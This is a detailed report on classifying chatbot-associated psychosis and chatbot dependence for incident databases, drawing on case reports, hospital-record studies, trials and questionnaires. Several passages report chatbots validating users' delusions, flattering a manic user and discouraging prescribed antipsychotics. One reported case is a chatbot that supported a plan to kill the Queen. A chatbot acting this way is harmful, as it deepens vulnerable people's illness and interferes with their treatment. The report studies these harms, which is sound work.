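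- It describes at least one psychotic symptom in enough detail to recognise it, or states that a clinician diagnosed a psychosis.
- The person conversed with a chatbot.
- The symptom began or got worse during the period of use, or within a month of the last conversation.

The one-month limit is an arbitrary convention, like the requirement of five out of eight symptoms in the Feighner criteria for depression. If the record includes dates, analysts can later choose a longer or shorter limit without rereading the reports.

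This category excludes beliefs that a user voices only in a role-play or a story. Odd beliefs that the person can still doubt belong under epistemic drift. If a relative reports a strange belief but nobody knows how firmly the person holds it, the coder can enter the case as provisional. Coders record earlier mental illness, drug use and lack of sleep in separate fields, and none of these rules out a case.

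The definition does not require the chatbot to have caused the psychosis. It would include a woman with schizophrenia who was using a chatbot for recipes when she relapsed after stopping her medicine. As in drug safety, assessors judge causation separately.

### Why many psychiatrists reject "AI psychosis"

The press made "AI psychosis" the common name for these cases in 2025, and psychiatrists soon objected to the term. *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (O'Toole, 2025) cites a September 2025 WIRED article in which James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, calls "psychosis" a misnomer and proposes "AI delusional disorder".

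MacCabe's objection rests on the symptoms. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, also in London, analysed 20 cases from the media and found clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thinking. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) also found that delusions were reported far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. Press accounts are weak evidence that a symptom was absent, because a reporter may not ask about voices or may leave them out. The girl in London with thousands of chatbot messages did hear voices. But clinicians who examined other patients have also found delusions without hallucinations, so the pattern does not come only from press accounts.

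The proposed replacement, "delusional disorder", does not fit some of the reported cases. Lehrer explains in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* that the diagnosis requires delusions that last at least a month without other prominent psychotic symptoms. Ms. A recovered from her first episode in about a week, and several other patients were manic. The DSM also lists delusional disorder among the psychotic disorders, so a doctor can correctly describe a lone delusion as psychosis. However, "psychosis" is a broad word that many readers take to mean something like schizophrenia.

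The other objection, that "AI psychosis" seems to name a cause, matters more for counting incidents. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, state that they use the term only as a descriptive label, but most people who read it in a headline will not see that caveat. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, the Harvard Medical School psychiatrist John Torous complains that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved, which hides any patients whom a chatbot did make ill. According to Lehrer, people also use it as a joke or for any unhealthy relationship with AI. "Chatbot-associated psychosis" keeps the broad medical term "psychosis", which covers the minority of cases with hallucinations, and makes no claim about cause.

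### An old pattern or a new one

In August 2023, before the idea had a name, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to report and gave hypothetical examples, such as a user who works out overnight with a chatbot how to save the planet and emails the plan to Al Gore. According to PsyPost, he argued that the "cognitive dissonance" between a chatbot seeming alive and the user knowing it is a machine could trigger psychosis in someone predisposed to it. Augustin and colleagues recount that he also thought few people understand how chatbots work, which leaves room for paranoid explanations.

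Østergaard now puts more emphasis on chatbots' tendency to validate what users believe. Developers could reduce this sycophancy through training, but even a chatbot that always disagreed with its users would seem alive, so that impression needs a different remedy. After the editorial, users and especially their relatives sent him their own accounts, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He called on clinicians to publish case reports.

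Sceptics such as Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, reply that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions, and that chatbots are the latest instance. The historical record supports them. Bokhari and colleagues cite James Tilly Matthews, whose case a doctor described in 1810. Matthews believed that a gang controlled him with an "air loom", a machine that used magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who blamed their thoughts and movements on "influencing machines". Slovenian hospital records from 1881 to 2000 show more delusions of influence and control after radio and television arrived.

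In an American outpatient programme, 104 of the 201 patients who had delusions between 2016 and 2024 had delusions about technology, and the odds of such a delusion rose by about 15% a year. Most of that period came before ChatGPT was released. An incident database could therefore record a growing number of delusions about AI because AI has become more prominent, even if chatbots were harming nobody. The case definition requires a conversation with a chatbot because a delusion about a chatbot does not show that the person has ever talked to one. Some patients in earlier studies had delusions about the internet although they had never used a computer.

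However, chatbots reply to their users, unlike radios and films. Torous notes that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but a chatbot is. Carlbring and Andersson accept that this difference may change the risk. Therapists support a patient while gently questioning the delusion, but chatbots have often failed to question it. Augustin and colleagues distinguish delusions about a technology from delusions that a person constructs through long interaction with it, and treat the second kind as a working hypothesis.

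The history explains what delusions are about better than it explains who develops them. If chatbots only supply new themes, the users who develop delusions would have had them about something else anyway, and the number of people with psychosis would not change. If the conversations also reinforce delusions, some people should become ill who would otherwise have stayed well, or should become ill sooner or recover more slowly. Evidence about past delusions involving air looms and radios cannot show which is the case. Bokhari and colleagues admit that their framework is hard to refute, since any new theme in a delusion can seem to confirm it.

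### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Torous and his colleagues Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, a patient adviser, proposed classifying cases by the chatbot's role. The catalyst example in the table comes from Lehrer, and the other examples come from Torous's interview with the *Harvard Gazette*.

| Role | Meaning | Example | What the role describes |
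|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness | A father asks about pi and, over more than 300 hours of conversation, develops a system of mathematics that alters reality | Cause |
| Amplifier | The chatbot makes existing symptoms worse | A patient who was managing an illness well stays up all night in a romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and withdraws from people | Cause |
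| Co-author | The chatbot and the user develop a harmful story that can lead to action | A British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen after a chatbot had supported his plan | Process |
| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | A person who is developing schizophrenia believes that a chatbot has supernatural powers | Content |

The typology improves on "AI psychosis" because it separates cases that need different responses. But a chatbot can have more than one role in a case, because the roles describe different aspects of it. A chatbot cannot be both the catalyst and the amplifier of the same symptom, since those roles differ in whether the symptom existed beforehand. It can be either one while also being a co-author, the object, or both. Lehrer uses the case of the father who asked about pi as an example of a chatbot as catalyst, but the father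 and the chatbot also developed the mathematics together over hundreds of hours, which makes the chatbot a co-author too. If he had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious, it would also have been the object.

Two coders who had to choose one role for the chatbot in his case could both be right and still disagree, which would lower kappa. They would agree more often if they recorded separately whether the chatbot started or worsened the symptoms, whether its replies helped to develop the belief, and whether the belief was about AI. This separation is particularly important for "object", because a belief about AI does not show whether the chatbot caused the illness. A chatbot could make someone ill by encouraging the delusion that it is a god, whereas Torous says that his patient's emerging schizophrenia would probably continue even without the chatbot.

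The boundary between catalyst and amplifier also depends on whose wording a coder uses. In the interview, an amplifier case requires a documented history of psychosis or delusions. In Lehrer's version, early warning symptoms are enough. Augustin and colleagues refer only to pre-existing psychiatric symptoms, and they reserve "catalyst" for previously healthy people. For a catalyst case, Torous requires only that the person had never had a psychotic illness. Ms. A had depression and anxiety but had never been psychotic, so hers could be a catalyst case under Torous's wording but not under that of Augustin and colleagues.

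### Patients in hospital records

In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a June 2026 preprint, Bergson and colleagues applied the four roles to patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched electronic health records from December 2022 to April 2026 for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then excluded records unrelated to AI and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients.

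| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Chatbot use that the raters judged to be AI psychosis | 28 |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no documented conversation with a chatbot | 28 |

A keyword search alone would have returned all 73 patients. Removing those with neutral use would have left 56 patients with delusions and some mention of AI, twice the number whom the raters judged to have AI psychosis. Someone has to read the notes to distinguish a man who believes that an AI has put a chip in his brain from a man who spent weeks discussing his divine mission with ChatGPT. Software that builds an incident database from news reports could also confuse such cases.

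The raters could also have missed chatbot use, because a patient's conversations would be missing from the notes if the clinician did not ask about chatbots. The raters would then have placed even a heavy user among the 28 patients with no documented use, so some of those patients may belong with the AI psychosis cases. When a source does not mention chatbot use, coders should enter "chatbot use unknown" rather than assume there was none.

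Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than among the other patients. People early in psychosis may be more vulnerable to a chatbot's influence, as the title of the preprint suggests. The difference may also arise because clinicians take a fuller history when someone first becomes ill, and so learn about chatbot use they would miss in a patient they have known for years.

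The raters chose "amplifier" for 18 of the 28 cases (64.3%). Only 11 patients were not in a first episode, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases must have involved a first episode of psychosis. Few of these seven or more patients could have had the documented history that Torous's wording requires. The raters must have counted symptoms from earlier in the same illness, as Lehrer's version allows. Under Torous's wording, some of these patients would have fitted neither category, because they already had symptoms when the chatbot became involved but had no recorded history of psychosis.

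Østergaard's group carried out a similar search in Denmark but looked for every kind of psychiatric harm. They examined the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found matches in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors read these notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients had used chatbots in potentially harmful ways. The OECD monitor's entry on the study omits this number.

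| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, symptoms of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, stress, and other problems | 16 in total, fewer than 5 for each |

The researchers gave each patient only one label, for the dominant problem, so a patient who was both deluded and suicidal appears once, and more than 11 patients may have had delusions. Five patients had eating disorders, and some of them used a chatbot to count calories. None of the categories of psychosis, dependence, epistemic drift and escalation of self-harm describes these five cases well, so a database needs an "other" category. Its staff should read those entries regularly to look for patterns.

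The Danish and American figures are not comparable. The Danish assessors were instructed to count a chatbot as possibly harmful even if it was only the object of a delusion, while the American raters put patients with delusions about chatbots in a separate group if the notes recorded no conversation with one. The Danish search also omitted the word "AI". "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 53.6% of the American patients with AI psychosis, so a search like the Danish one might have missed many of the rest.

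The Danish notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Petrova points out that doctors in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots. The counts of 38 harmful cases and 32 constructive ones therefore cannot show how common either kind of use is among patients.

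### Neighbouring conditions

Mania is an episode of abnormally high mood and energy. Severe mania often includes delusions, so a manic patient can also meet the definition of chatbot-associated psychosis. Doctors in Denmark have described a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market. His smartwatch showed he generally slept about eight hours a night, which is unusual in mania, and his doctors considered both a manic episode and a brief psychotic disorder. They became confident that it was mania only months later, when they read his chat log and saw how grandiose his ideas had been.

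The entry "Delusion" would have been correct throughout, whichever diagnosis the coder recorded beside it. A person with mania but no delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking does not meet the case definition and needs a code for mania alone.

In substance-induced psychosis, a drug or medicine brings on the symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study its link to AI. He had no hallucinations.

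In the transcript, ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. It also discouraged the antipsychotic olanzapine, which he then refused in the emergency department, citing a chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had been taking the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. His recovery does not help to separate the effects of the drugs from those of ChatGPT, because he stopped taking drugs, slept, received treatment and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time.

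The case still meets the definition, since his delusions developed during heavy chatbot use. Excluding it because of the drugs would remove a case with a full transcript and leave its clearest harm, his refusal of treatment, unrecorded. The coder should record the delusions, the doctors' diagnosis and each drug, and use the causality grade to assess how much the chatbot contributed.

In induced delusional disorder, or *folie à deux*, one person passes a delusion to another, who often regards the first as an authority. A chatbot and its user can likewise reinforce an idea between them, but the chatbot has no illness or belief to pass on, and the user often introduces the idea. Coders should therefore reserve the diagnosis for delusions passed between people. If a woman develops a delusion in conversation with a chatbot and her husband adopts it from her, she has a chatbot-associated psychosis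 and he has an induced delusion. If he never used the chatbot, he does not meet the case definition, although the database should link the two records.

A chatbot can also harm someone with psychosis by undermining treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone, he had barely improved. A support worker discovered that he spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors replaced his tablets with long-acting injections, and he agreed to limit his chatbot use and turn to other people for support. His delusions became less intense over about three months.

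He was already psychotic when his chatbot use escalated, so the timing does not suggest that the chatbot, Noah, triggered his psychosis. It may instead have prolonged the illness by interfering with his medication. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas observed that his stability closely followed whether he kept to his injections, which fits that explanation, though he was also using the chatbot less. The case definition requires evidence that his symptoms got worse, but the published account describes only limited improvement. Interference with treatment should have its own code because a company could reduce it by preventing its chatbot from advising people to stop prescribed medicines, even if delusions proved much harder to address.

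### How common the cases are

Torous, who treats people with psychosis, expected a wave of new patients when he read about AI psychosis, but none came. He told the Harvard Gazette that his colleagues were not seeing people arrive at hospital because of AI either, and that he was comfortable calling catalyst cases very rare. Østergaard, however, does not expect harmful chatbot use in general to be rare. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he calls the 38 Danish patients the "tip of the iceberg" because his group could find only cases that staff had written down.

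Torous's estimate concerns people whom a chatbot made psychotic for the first time, and he thinks chatbots play the other roles more often, whereas Østergaard means every kind of harm to people with mental illness. The Vanderbilt study is compatible with both views. Its raters chose "amplifier" most often, as Torous would expect, and they also could find only cases that clinicians had recorded.

Other clinicians' counts suggest that some cases go unrecorded. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, a quarter of the number the records search found across the whole medical centre in more than three years. The psychologist may see an unusual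 group of patients, and clinicians with such cases may have been more willing to answer the survey. The Danish student's case is firmer evidence. He mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed it up, and his doctors learned how much it had mattered only after he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Like its figure for suicidal users, this estimate does not measure how many people the chatbot harmed. Psychiatric services could find out how many chatbot-associated cases they miss by asking every new patient about chatbot use, as they already do about alcohol and drugs. They would have to ask patients without psychosis too, to learn whether heavy use is more common among those with psychosis.

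## Dependence on chatbots

Clinicians who ask every patient about chatbots will also meet people who have no psychotic symptoms but say they are addicted. Users, relatives and reporters use "addicted" to describe at least four patterns, none of which is harmful in every case.

| Pattern | Example | When it counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A programmer keeps a chatbot open all day | Never by itself; the hours belong in the exposure fields |
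| Compulsive use | A student deletes the app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Monday | When her grades, sleep or friendships suffer and she still can't stop |
| Emotional reliance | A man confides in a companion bot instead of his wife | When his marriage suffers and he carries on |
| Practical reliance | A manager consults a chatbot before every decision | When he can no longer do his job without it, gets into trouble for that, and carries on |

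For incident reports, dependence means impaired control over chatbot use, or reliance on a chatbot, that continues despite harm to the person's life. A person has impaired control when they use a chatbot more than they intend to and fail to cut down.

Researchers do not use the word "dependence" consistently. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that some treat dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others regard dependence as the milder problem. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes dependence as frequent use and a perceived need, which may not involve loss of control or clear impairment. An incident database that adopted this meaning would count many contented users.

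### Gaming disorder as a model

Neither the DSM nor ICD-11 contains a diagnosis of chatbot addiction. The nearest recognised condition is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization added to ICD-11 in 2018. A person with gaming disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences. This pattern must also cause significant impairment, for example at work, at school or in the family. The pattern normally lasts at least 12 months, but a clinician can diagnose the disorder sooner if the symptoms are severe.

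DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. A diagnosis requires five of nine criteria within 12 months, including preoccupation, escapism and a need to play more and more. An enthusiast could meet several of these without harm to the rest of their life. ICD-11 always requires impairment, so it is the better model for incident reports.

The ICD-11 diagnosis of gaming disorder was controversial from the start. The Entertainment Software Association, a game industry trade body with a commercial interest in the outcome, complained that it "recklessly trivializes real mental health issues", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO makes gaming disorder diagnosis official*. A professor quoted in Global Issues' *Gaming Disorder* (2018) raised a more serious doubt, saying nobody knew how far the disorder was a separate problem and how far it reflected anxiety, depression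 or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Supporters of such diagnoses reply that the harm is real whatever its cause, and that people with an unrecognised problem go without help.

The same disagreement extends to chatbots. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) warn against treating habitual use as an illness. They would call a behaviour addictive only if there were convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and they find no such evidence for chatbots. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) takes the risk more seriously and compares chatbots to drugs, which many people use without becoming addicted but which ruin other people's lives. The comparison rightly suggests that a minority can be badly affected even when the average user is not, but it does not provide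 the evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues require.

The two sides may disagree more about research than about individuals. A man who is distressed, has lost his job because he chats all night, and has tried and failed to stop would meet all four of the critics' conditions. The critics object that the existing questionnaires don't identify people like him.

### What the scales measure

Researchers have written at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, according to Vasiliu, and few studies compare them. The table shows five scales from the wider literature.

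| Scale | Items | What they ask about | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control, impairment | 1,040 Taiwanese adults; consistent when repeated |
| Dependence on AI scale | 5 | Vulnerability, performance, image, validation from others, fear of becoming obsolete | 528 university students |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI scale | 6 | Preoccupation, loss of control, escape, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict | A reworded version fitted well among 677 people |
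| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Trust, compulsive consultation, difficulty without a chatbot | One factor explains about 58% of the variation in answers |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Practical and relationship dependency, scored separately | Spanish and Turkish versions support the two-part structure |

Many of these questions come from older addiction scales. Six of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed used adapted social media addiction scales, others adapted scales for smartphones or computers, and one borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. The Generative AI Addiction scale comes from a scale for the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Researchers have also adapted newer questionnaires from one product to another. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* reports replacing "conversational AI" with "generative AI" in the six-item scale,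 and *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* describes the same change, producing items such as "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success".

That item is good because it asks directly about impaired control. But Vasiliu points out that the method is circular. If researchers take the symptoms of addiction, insert the word "chatbot" and find that some people agree, they have assumed that chatbot problems resemble addiction without testing it. Good statistical fit does not solve this, because it shows only that the answers correlate as expected. The problem predates chatbots. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions social media scales that use substance-use criteria to produce a single total score.

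Some questionnaires also combine several patterns into one score. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study whose questionnaire included the items "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first concerns compulsive use and the second emotional reliance, while the third may only mean that the person finds ChatGPT useful. On the five-item Dependence on AI scale, an employee who worries about falling behind younger colleagues could plausibly score high without finding it hard to stop using AI.

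The LLM-D12 avoids some of this by measuring practical and emotional reliance separately. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), people who used chatbots several times a day scored higher on practical dependency than people who used them less than daily, but the two groups did not differ on relationship dependency. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), one relationship item performed so poorly that it was a candidate for removal. Young adults also seem to see dependence mainly as reliance. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared scale answers with whether participants considered themselves dependent, and reliance was the most prominent theme among the items that showed a difference.

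Coders cannot yet use any scale to determine who has been harmed. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off. Published rates of dependence therefore vary, from 17% of Chinese adolescents to 33% of a group of undergraduates in Zimbabwe. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A report form can include a scale score as extra information, but a high score alone should not be enough to classify someone as a case.

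### Trials and experiments

Most research on chatbot dependence cannot show what causes it. Diel and colleagues found 36 articles on the subject, of which 19 measured use and symptoms at one point in time and looked for correlations. They classed only one as longitudinal and one as experimental.

The main randomised trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Their measure of emotional dependence covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. A separate measure of problematic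 use covered compulsive use and its consequences.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial more emotionally dependent (a regression coefficient of 0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04), even after adjustment for their earlier scores. They were also lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chatted longer.

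Among people who used the chatbot for the same time each day, users of either voice were less dependent than users of text, and people who had personal conversations were less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These differences were small. The difference between voice and text is also hard to interpret because voice made people chat longer. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Comparing people with equal daily use therefore matches unusually keen text users with less keen voice users, which partly undoes the randomisation.

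The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people dependent, because every participant used it. Average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, far less than someone who talks to a companion bot for five hours a night.

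*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) nevertheless cites the trial as the most direct evidence that emotional reliance can grow out of routine use. It argues that people who happen to receive good emotional support from a chatbot return for more, and then find human support, which is less predictable, worse by comparison. This could plausibly explain how people become reliant without deciding to. To test it, researchers would need to follow ordinary users for longer and compare them with people who use no chatbot.

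Huang and colleagues surveyed Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart, with five questions adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. Vasiliu reports that the share with AI dependence rose from 17% to 24%. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The use of AI to escape bad feelings or replace company mediated the link. This gives some support to critics who see such use as a sign of another problem, at least in that age group and over one semester. The use can still be harmful, because a depressed boy who chats all night to escape his mood may fail his exams through lack of sleep.

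Sycophancy could encourage reliance by making a chatbot more pleasant to return to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more.

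The evidence for "dependence" in the title is weaker than the evidence on judgement. Participants rated how likely they were to use the model for similar questions in future, according to the preprint of the same name (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The sycophantic group rated this 13% higher. Intending to return is different from impaired control, since people also intend to return to a good dentist. The comparison chatbot was also told to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may reflect reluctance to return to a harsh critic. The experiments show a possible first step towards reliance after a single conversation, but they do not show how many people go further.

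### Accounts from people who say they are addicted

Forum posts describe more serious problems than the experiments could produce. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 communities. Agreement among three coders, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.69 at first. They disagreed mainly about posts that discussed addiction in general. After the researchers restricted the study to people who described their own addiction, kappa rose to 0.78 on a new sample.

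Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom.

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use dominates thoughts and behaviour | 109 | 55.3% |
| Use conflicts with other tasks and impairs normal functioning | 63 | 32.0% |
| Difficulty managing emotions | 47 | 23.9% |
| Inability to cut down | 45 | 22.8% |
| Distress when unable to use it | 38 | 19.3% |

The most common symptom, preoccupation, is not a harm under the definition of dependence. Compulsive use counts only when someone both fails to cut down and suffers because of their use, so at most 45 of the 334 entries (13%) clearly described it. The true figure could be higher, since people leave things out of short comments. The search terms selected only people who already called their use an addiction, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many users are affected.

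Shen and colleagues sorted most of the entries into three types. In 125 the person was absorbed in fictional role-play, in 86 they had become attached to a chatbot as a companion, and in 13 they could not stop asking questions. Different remedies seemed to help with different types, and substitute activities seemed more promising for role-play. This is a good reason to record what someone used the chatbot for.

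Two other studies of Reddit posts point to harms coders could look for. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17, and found reports of lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal and Bogucka, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts about AI companions. Coach and guardian companions brought practical benefits such as personal growth, but they were associated more often than soulmate companions with signs of addiction, such as disrupted daily life and damaged offline relationships. Coders who look for dependence only in romantic relationships with chatbots will therefore miss cases.

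### Testing the definition

Vasiliu summarises a case that shows why hours of use are a poor guide to dependence. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, less than many people spend watching television. But his sleep and work suffered, he could not stop thinking about the idol, and he kept using the chatbot despite this. He meets the definition if the harm lasted long enough. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and avoid romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days.

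By contrast, a housebound woman who talks to a companion bot for six hours a day and feels better for it is not a case, because nothing in her life has got worse. This holds even though she relies on the bot emotionally and would score high on most scales. Having few friends doesn't make her a case either, if she had few before. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. That loneliness may be a reason for the chatbot use rather than a result of it. The woman would become a case if she began to turn away visitors or skip medical appointments to keep chatting, and continued as her health or friendships declined. A coder can notice such a change only if the report describes her life both before and after she started using the chatbot.

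Grief over a lost chatbot is harder to classify. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief and anger. Vasiliu likens these reactions to withdrawal and sees a pattern similar to addiction. But grief and withdrawal symptoms can both occur without addiction. People grieve when a friend moves abroad, and patients can have withdrawal symptoms after stopping an antidepressant they took as prescribed. Distress after a company changes or withdraws a chatbot should therefore have its own code. It should count as dependence only if the person was already using the chatbot despite harm.

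A separate code for harm that follows the removal of a chatbot feature also helps prevent misleading statistics. When a company removes a feature, perhaps for safety reasons, many users are affected on the same day, so a database would receive a burst of reports just afterward. If coders entered them all as dependence, the dependence would appear to have begun with the removal.

The third hard case is a student who cannot write without a chatbot. Needing a tool is not always harmful, since many adults cannot do long division without a calculator and come to no harm. Similarly, a dyslexic student who uses a chatbot to make her good ideas readable, and passes the course, is using a helpful aid. A student meets the definition if she fails a supervised exam because she has stopped practising, and then lets the chatbot write her next essay. This kind of decline is plausible given experiments in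 which people who had handed mental work to a chatbot did worse on later tasks, as Diel and colleagues report, although the results on critical thinking conflict and nobody has studied the long-term effects. The coder still has to establish that the student could once write unaided, or that the course required her to learn.

### Why databases miss dependence

The AI Incident Database requires a specific event, and dependence seldom involves one. If a man dependent on a chatbot sees his friends a little less each month for a year, there is no single date to report. If his chatbot use leads to his death, a database is likely to record the death but leave out his gradual withdrawal from his friends.

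The person affected may also see nothing to report. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the flattering chatbot as fair and objective, and someone who values a chatbot's company is unlikely to report it as harmful. Others know they have a problem and hide it; deceiving others about how much one plays is one of the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. Relatives may notice only that someone is always using their phone. The company can see how long someone uses the chatbot but not the effects on their life, such as a failed exam. A figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users with heightened emotional attachment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, therefore cannot replace reports from users and relatives.

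A database could make dependence countable by setting a threshold that turns a gradual process into something a coder can check. A report would count as a case when it meets all of these criteria:

- It describes failed attempts to stop or cut down, or reliance on a chatbot for company, comfort, decisions or tasks.
- It names at least one specific harm and connects it to the chatbot use, such as a failed course, a lost job, a broken relationship, missed treatment or weeks of poor sleep.
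- The use or reliance continued for at least a month after the harm began.

The second criterion requires a stated connection because a man who chats all day after losing his job in a factory closure has not been harmed by chatting. Recording the connection doesn't establish that it is true; the causality grade covers that. The one-month minimum in the third criterion is a convention, like the one-month limit for chatbot-associated psychosis, so coders should also record the full duration. A twelve-month minimum, as in gaming disorder, would delay reports until the company had replaced the model, while a minimum of a few days would include a man who chats through five sleepless nights during a manic episode.

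The date of the incident would be the date of the first specific harm, such as a failed exam, and a separate field would give an approximate date for the start of heavy use. The person does not have to agree that the chatbot harmed them. Vasiliu's provisional criteria require that someone continue use despite knowing the consequences, but ICD-11 requires only that the consequences have occurred, which suits reports from relatives better. If the person disputes a relative's account, the coder should record both versions. Reports below the threshold can stay in the database as descriptions of exposure, not counted as harms, until someone adds new information.

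## Epistemic drift

After weeks of conversation with a chatbot, people who are neither psychotic nor dependent on it can come to believe things they would once have doubted. Some researchers call this epistemic drift ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). The term has no settled clinical definition, and researchers use it in different ways.

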